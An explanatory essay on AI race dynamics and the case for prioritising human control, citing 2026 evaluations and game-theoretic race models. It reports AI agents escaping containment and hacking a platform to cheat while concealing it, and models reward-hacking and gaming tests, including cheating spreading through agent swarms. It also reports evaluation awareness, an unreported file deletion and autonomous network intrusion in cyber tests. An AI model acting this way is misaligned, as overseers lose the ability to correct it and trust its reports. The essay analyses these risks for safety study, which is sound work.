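# Racing dynamics in advanced AI development and the case for prioritising control

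## What the AI race is, and what control means

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state speeds up its work on artificial intelligence because it expects a reward for being first or fears a rival's lead. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest publicly available models. Chinese companies are some months behind, and the governments of both countries treat leadership in AI as a source of national power.

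The heads of the American companies have also said that the technology is moving too fast. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Google then released four models in seven weeks.

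The dispute over what to do involves two questions. The first is whether progress reduces the danger by itself, since a system that makes fewer mistakes and follows instructions better might also be safer. If it does not, the second is whether a developer or government should go faster to stay ahead of less careful rivals, or put human control first and accept somewhat slower progress.

### The terms

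Capability is what an AI system can do at its best. Reliability is how consistently it does what people asked, across repeated runs, changed conditions and rare cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the two can differ. On a test of factual knowledge across many subjects, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly. But Artificial Analysis, which ran the test, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that when it does not know an answer, it guesses 59% of the time instead of saying so.

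Alignment concerns whether a system acts on the aims its developers and users intend. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin says that the agents did this to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them, and that they concealed it. The agents had ample capability, but they pursued something other than the honest work OpenAI wanted.

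Human control is people's ability to understand, direct, correct and stop an AI system. An engineer has control over a coding agent if she can follow what it is doing, change its instructions, undo its edits and halt it halfway through. Control matters most where alignment is in doubt, because it lets people recover after discovering that a system has the wrong aim.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Writers disagree about how bad things must get before the phrase applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats loss of control as a separate risk from poor reliability and sets a high bar, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because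 it confines the term to catastrophes, which call for a different kind of response. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines loss of control more broadly, as the point when an operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state, and it grades warnings from 0 to 5. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so even a chatbot slipping past one of its restrictions technically counts. Martin writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control" of its agents in the Hugging Face case. That description is fair on the graded view, but it would meet the stricter definition only if OpenAI had been unable to regain control or had done so at extreme cost.

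People can also give control away. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same. A bank has passively lost control if it lets a model decide its loans and, after some years, employs nobody who could decide them without the model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that enough disruption can also cause loss of control, even if no AI system ends up in charge. For example, if a faulty system brings down a payment network, neither people nor the AI system control the network.

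The remaining terms describe where the race might lead. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Such a system could do the work of a competent accountant one week and a competent patent lawyer the next, with no more briefing than a human replacement would need. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would outperform people in science, strategy, persuasion and nearly everything else by the kind of margin chess programs have had over every human player at chess for years.

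Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, in the extreme case without human involvement. OpenAI already assesses its models for this ability. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, covers self-improvement alongside biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Evaluators have also begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research in practice.

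Martin argues that if models that build their successors are more capable than the humans who design them, "by definition we have lost our ability to impose our will on them". But greater capability does not rule out control by definition, since patients constrain surgeons who know far more than they do, through licences, second opinions and courts. It is a real worry that comparable checks might fail against a system that outperformed the people doing the checking, but whether they would is an empirical question.

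### Three rivalries under one name

The word "race" covers at least three contests. One is commercial rivalry, in which companies compete for customers, staff and investment. Over eight days in July 2026, new models from OpenAI, Meta and xAI matched or undercut a price that a Chinese model had set a week earlier. In the same period, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 came within one and three points respectively of the then-leading Claude Fable 5, at roughly a third of its cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Investors add to the pressure. Martin notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for a slowdown, and that AI stocks fell in the days after.

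Strategic rivalry is competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, for relative power. Governments pursue it with instruments that no company has, such as export controls on advanced chips. The two countries may have different goals. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes an American bet on frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, that could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A country without the best model can still lead in how many people and firms around the world build on its models. Whether China is racing towards superintelligence at all is disputed.

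An arms race is a competition between states for superior armed forces. Britain and Germany, for example, competed to build battleships from 1897 until war broke out in 1914. The closest counterpart in AI is the development of autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a human decision. This contest overlaps with the other two because armed forces also buy general-purpose models from commercial developers, but a remedy for one contest may do little for another. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not slow the sale of chatbots, and an American law that bound every American developer equally could ease the commercial pressure among them without binding Chinese developers.

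### Contests that end and contests that do not

When two firms race for a patent, the first to finish takes the prize, the runner-up has largely wasted its money, and both can then stop. Airlines and carmakers compete without a finish line. A firm that gets ahead benefits until a rival catches up, and one that falls three months behind loses some sales and tries again. The difference matters for safety because it affects how much a company loses by being cautious. A company that spends an extra month on testing gives up roughly a month's advantage in an open-ended competition, but it may lose everything if the finish line is near and a rival is close behind.

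People who see a finish line in AI tend to place it at AGI, at superintelligence, or at the point where recursive self-improvement begins. They expect a leader whose models accelerate its own research to extend its lead until it has a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Fast progress alone would not produce that advantage. If a follower trails by three months and its models accelerate its research in the same way, it still reaches every milestone three months after the leader. The gap in capability at any given moment grows, because both make more progress in three months than they used to. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those three months to block the follower, or keep some advantage in chips or methods that the follower could not obtain.

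### Who is competing, and how close they are

The autumn of 2026 looked much more like the open-ended kind of competition. The Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is a widely used composite of nine tests that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58 points. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By mid-November, Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, which has 65 points in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

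Google's place near the top was recent. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) recorded a 12-point gain over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on an earlier version of the index. With that gain, Google matched OpenAI's best model at the time and returned to the top three.

The four-point gap between first and third place is small, given that Claude Opus 5.5 alone ranges from 35 to 58 points depending on how much computation it may use per task. The order also changes with the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but rates it weak at software engineering. In October, no model led all nine parts of the Intelligence Index. Six models shared the top places, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, which came first on a coding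 test.

These scoreboards mostly measure capability. In the Intelligence Index, the component that rewards a model for not making things up counts for 5% of the total, and no component tests whether people can correct or stop the system. A company competing for first place therefore has little to gain there from work on control.

The gap between the United States and China is easiest to see in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The best of these models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights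 were released on 4 November, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release.

There are also longer estimates. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival model. All these figures may understate the lead because, as Raschka points out, companies can have stronger models that they have not released.

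Even so, a lag of a few months limits what one careful company can achieve alone. The company can monitor its own service, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw a model that misbehaves. But on Raschka's measure, a downloadable model of similar overall ability appears about three months later, and nobody can recall its weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

### Between racing and stopping

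Most serious proposals lie somewhere between racing and stopping, the two options that public argument often presents. A developer that races outright takes precautions only when they do not slow it down. Under conditional development, a developer keeps building but commits in advance to having stated safeguards in place before it continues work on, or releases, a model that reaches a stated level of capability. Companies publish these commitments as safety frameworks. A waiting period goes further and bars a company, for a set time, from using a new model to improve later ones. Pacing limits the rate of capability progress without halting it. A moratorium halts a defined kind of development, by agreement or by law, either temporarily or indefinitely.

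Putting control first is compatible with several of these. It means choosing control over speed when the two conflict. How much this slows development depends on how quickly the safeguards are ready.

Martin argues for pacing AI development rather than pausing it. He starts from what he calls a collective fatalism in the industry, the belief that if someone can invent a technology, sooner or later someone will. If so, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the best hope is to slow development enough for guardrails to catch up. But the same premise counts against pacing, since a rival who would ignore a pause would also overtake a company that chose to go slower. Nor does it rule out a temporary halt, which could allow time for a particular safeguard without preventing the invention for ever.

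Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists have modelled formally. Each side would be better off if both held back, but neither dares to hold back alone. An executive can therefore call for a slowdown and keep releasing models without contradiction, if the proposed limit would bind every competitor at once.

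## Whether more capable and more reliable AI is safer AI

The simplest argument for moving fast is that more capable and more reliable AI is also safer. If that is true, a developer who speeds up reduces the danger, and much of the case for holding back no longer applies.

### The case that better models are safer

Much of the harm AI does comes from incompetence, as when a chatbot invents a drug dose or a coding agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder. A better model would do less of this damage. Better models are also better at inferring what people leave unsaid. A model that understands ordinary language can work out that a manager who asks it to cut costs does not want it to cancel the fire insurance. This makes it less prone to the failure that early writers on AI safety worried about, in which a machine carries out an order to the letter with ruinous results.

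Capable models can also do safety work that people could not do alone. After some of its models got into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for other cases, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. An earlier, less thorough AI-run search had missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

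Defenders can use the same skills that make models useful to attackers. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring how frontier models could help protect public services, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

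Another argument is based on the history of other technologies. Flying was dangerous in the 1920s and is now among the safest ways to travel, largely because investigators traced crashes to their causes and manufacturers, airlines and regulators removed those causes. On this view, a developer who holds a model back also delays the experience that would make the next one safer.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while people stayed in charge, and they reject treating it as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.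 They respond to the fear of misaligned AI by arguing that organisations hand over responsibility gradually. A hospital or bank gives a new system its most consequential decisions only after the system has performed well on smaller ones. A system that badly misread what people wanted would fail at those smaller decisions, long before it could cause a catastrophe.

In September 2026, Narayanan applied the argument to AI research, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work AI now does. He pointed to software companies, many of which now use AI to write nearly all their code. These companies still need engineers and release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, while people keep the loosely defined work between tasks. He thinks this bottleneck is good for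 safety. People don't need to check every task if the whole process has enough points where they can step in and developers invest in human understanding and AI control. Under those conditions, he writes, "increasing AI capabilities doesn't have to be bad for safety".

Narayanan thinks capability and safety can rise together if people stay involved in the process, which is a weaker claim than the slogan that better AI is safer AI. He thinks they might not rise together under full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved. He considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a developer uses. So he and the advocates of slowing down agree that human control matters, but they disagree about how likely it is to last under ordinary incentives.

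### Failure rates and numbers of failures

A falling failure rate makes each use of a system safer. The total harm also depends on how often people use the system and on how bad each failure is:

expected harm = failure rate × number of uses × average harm per failure

Suppose an AI agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, and people give it 1 million tasks a year. It then fails 1,000 times a year. Its successor fails once in 10,000 tasks, but people give it 100 million tasks a year because it is much more reliable, so it fails 10,000 times a year. The failure rate would have had to drop to 1 in 100,000 to keep the number of failures at 1,000.

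An optimist could fairly reply that the successor also did a hundred times as much work, so people got ten times as much benefit for each failure. If the failures are small and separate, such as wrong restaurant bookings, the extra work is worth the extra failures. For the same reason, few people want to return to the air travel of the 1920s, when there were far fewer flights but each was much more likely to crash.

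The trade-off looks worse if some failures can do damage far beyond the user's affairs. If one failure in a million were catastrophic, the first agent would cause 0.001 catastrophes a year on average, and its successor, though ten times more reliable, would cause 0.01. If the successor's greater capability also made each failure ten times as likely to be catastrophic, it would cause 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

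Those numbers are invented, but low rates do add up to large totals in practice. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, runs public competitions to get past models' safeguards. In one competition recorded in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8%, or 157,308, succeeded.

Greater capability mostly affects the last term, the harm per failure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timing is one executive's judgement, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If systems go wrong as often as before but can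 do more, their worst failures will cause more harm.

Reliability can also weaken the checks around a system, which is one route to passive loss of control. A reviewer who finds a mistake in one output out of 10,000, rather than one in twenty, soon reads less closely. Eventually the employer stops paying for the review, and the remaining mistakes go uncaught.

### Consistent pursuit of the wrong aim

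A system can reliably do what people ask without sharing their aim. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The company wants a working program, but training has given the agent the aim of passing tests. The agent fixes the program when that is the easiest way to pass, which makes it look dependable, but it alters the tests when that is easier. As the agent becomes more capable, it gets better at both, and its pass rate approaches 100% whichever method it uses.

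Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for it in July 2026. It reviewed its own cyber tests of five frontier models and counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat. An AI monitor read each model's full reasoning and actions. The monitor could miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

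All five models cheated, and at least some of them understood the rules they were breaking. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but still carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI later asked the models what they had done, they called it wrong less than half the time, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports. The optimist's point about comprehension does not help here, because these models did not need a better grasp of the instructions.

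AISI also warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work.

It is harder to tell whether the rate of cheating itself rises or falls with capability, because people give better models harder tasks. An agent has little reason to cheat on a task it can easily do honestly. It has more reason to cheat near the limit of its ability, and that limit rises as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested agents from four companies in February and March 2026. On hard tasks, 16% of the agents' successes involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings. A later model might do those tasks honestly and still cheat as often on the harder ones people give it next.

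Minor cheating may also lead to more serious misbehaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic published research in which models that had learned to cheat during training later developed more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, as InternetUA (2026) notes in a Ukrainian account of Gray Swan's results. If that finding holds generally, a developer who tolerates cheating on trivial exercises is taking a larger risk than it seems.

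### What a clean test record proves

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from earned trust depends on what good performance in small matters can prove about large ones. Part of the answer is statistical. Suppose a system's true failure rate is p, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, they set that chance to 5%:

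(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A thousand trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. To support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 failure-free trials. A system that passed that test could still fail 10,000 times a year if it handled 100 million tasks a year. To show that it would fail no more than once a year on average, testers would need 300 million failure-free trials, equal to three years of use. No developer tests on that scale before a release, so evidence for very low failure rates has to come from elsewhere, such as an understanding of why the system behaves as it does.

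The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Both assumptions are less secure when agents work in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate get away with it. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated.

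The habit also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of what teammates had done, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested only agents without cheating neighbours would find the 2% rate and miss the 44% rate. This gap matters in practice because these models are now commonly used in swarms.

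A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of the company's safety argument, that models might be aware of evaluations more often than Anthropic believes and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger. Even a very large number of tests without misbehaviour would therefore prove very little about a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested, or about its successor if the tendency to misbehave appears only at a larger scale.

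Finally, a clean test record is reliable only if testers can spot failures. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, observes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at recognising cheats. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can automatically detect whether an agent took one. This gives a dependable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still invent one that nobody planted. NIST, the American standards agency, searched past test transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but it warns that its search tool may have missed others.

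### Two results for GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its public tracker of safety tests, and AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra stood out in both.

Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A model cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The stakes in such cases are small, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that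 a model that cheats there may do worse when the stakes are higher.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest.

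The best recent evidence for the optimists is that the three models leading the Intelligence Index all cheated in fewer than one run in ten. Among Google's models, the cheating rate fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for the newer and much stronger Gemini 4 Neon. Evidently, a highly capable model does not have to cheat often.

Cheating rates do not simply follow capability, though. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Index and cheated five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, cheated in only 1.1% of runs. The results cluster by company, which fits better with differences in how developers train their models than with models becoming honest as they become more intelligent. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can reduce cheating if they work at it. A company that puts all its effort into capability should not expect the same result.

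It is unclear how far the 0.8% can be trusted. Five clean repeats of a single variant are statistically compatible with a cheating rate of up to 45% on that variant, so the average is much more informative than the result for any one scenario. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the deeper problem that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model behave better or has taught it to do well on that kind of alignment test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents models from learning the answers but not from learning to recognise this kind of test. OpenAI praised the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, for respecting the boundaries of its tasks, but independent tests found it overstepping them, according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on a security company's site.

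AISI tested what the models can do on request. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. In earlier networks of this kind, AISI had planted a weakness for the models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted weakness, because the aim was to see whether a model could discover and exploit a way in by itself.

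GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

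The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, no security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect what the models do in public use, where the safeguards are on.

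Even so, the change has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts against a hardened network. Its true success rate could still be as low as 78%, but an attacker needs to get in only once, so a dozen runs are enough to establish the danger. Equally firm evidence that a model would never attack would take far more runs.

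GPT-6.2 Astra broke in, as AISI wanted it to, so AISI's result doesn't suggest that the model misbehaved. Gray Swan measured what the model does for users with innocent purposes, who benefit from its improved reliability. Criminals would benefit too, because a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful instructions better unless something stops it.

Safeguards are meant to do that, and Gray Swan tested those too. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons, against 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Both rates are low, and the stronger model again did better. But if each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can prevent many of those attempts by noticing a persistent user and closing the account, which is a form of control rather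 than an improvement to the model.

Optimists can point out that a company could also spend $168 to run the same model against its own network, find the way in first and close it. Whether that favours defence depends on who acts sooner and how long repairs take. A hospital with old equipment and two technicians may learn of a weakness in an afternoon and need months to fix it, while an attacker can use it the same day. Better models help both sides find weaknesses faster, but they speed up repairs only if the defender can afford to install and test the fix.

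### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* explains in detail why a leading developer thought its models were safe. Its argument about misalignment rests on three main claims: the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from Anthropic, severe misalignment is unlikely to run through a model's behaviour without the company knowing, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did go wrong. Anthropic is least confident in the safeguards in the worst case, rating harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

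In October 2026 METR published an outside assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

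The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

If a system is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that protection disappears as capabilities improve. A simple catch on a medicine cabinet is enough while a two-year-old cannot open it. Once the child can, the parent needs a better lock or a child who knows to leave the medicine alone. Given METR's finding, AI developers are in a similar position. Current models may be safe enough, but their successors will need stronger evidence of alignment or stronger safeguards to be equally safe.

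Earlier assessments suggest that the margin has been shrinking. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from the company's models of that summer at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the earlier one. METR's tests from February and March also suggest a shrinking margin. According to URIBurner's summary, the agents of that time could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, meaning copies of an AI system running without the developer's permission, but were again not capable enough to make it robust.

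It is hard to tell whether alignment and monitoring are improving quickly enough to protect people once AI's limited capability no longer does. Optimists can cite Gray Swan's results and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts as evidence of improvement, but Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

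Faster progress leaves less time to find such methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If capability grows twice as fast, safety assurances based on limited capability hold for about half as long.

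## How competition changes the incentive to be careful

Stronger safeguards will be ready in time only if developers devote money, staff and time to them, and a developer that expects to lose the race by being cautious has a reason to invest less. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study this pressure with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models are too simple to predict what a particular company or government will do, but they show which assumptions lead to racing and which to restraint.

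Most of this work looks for equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player could gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everybody. Martin compared the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. In several of the models, however, each side would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

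### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

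A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because it only matters who won if the AI works. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives

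s = µ/(e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

When µ = 2, differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. In this case, two teams with maximum enmity choose complete safety, but five such teams choose s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If those five teams had a larger stake in one another's success, so that e fell to 0.5, they would choose s = 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

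In this model, knowledge of rivals' progress raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with µ = 2 and maximum enmity, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows every team's capability. With full knowledge, the leader can see the size of its lead, Δ. The runner-up could still win by cutting its own safety to just below the leader's safety minus Δ, and it will do so as long as winning is worth the extra risk. Winning is no longer worth it once the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity, so the leader settles there. The leader can therefore take full precautions if its lead is long, but takes almost none if its lead is tiny.

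Adding more teams also raises the risk in nearly every version of the model. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues' result about tiny leads assumes that the smallest lead guarantees victory. It would be alarming if it applied directly, because four points separated the top three companies on the Intelligence Index in November 2026. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck affect who wins as well. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly decide the race. When luck matters more, openness is often safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete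 less. Real AI research involves plenty of luck, so Armstrong and colleagues' result is a weak argument for keeping test results secret.

### Near and distant finish lines

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who tend to imitate those who earn more instead of calculating an equilibrium. Pairs of developers race over many rounds. Each round brings in some income b, which the two share according to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

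If the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the income along the way, and c hardly matters. When everyone works unsafely, they all finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Universal caution is therefore better for the developers as a group if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation requires more than that. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, which adds up to one and a half prizes over the two cases. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Because one and a half is three times a half, caution spreads only if

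p > 1 − 1/(3s)

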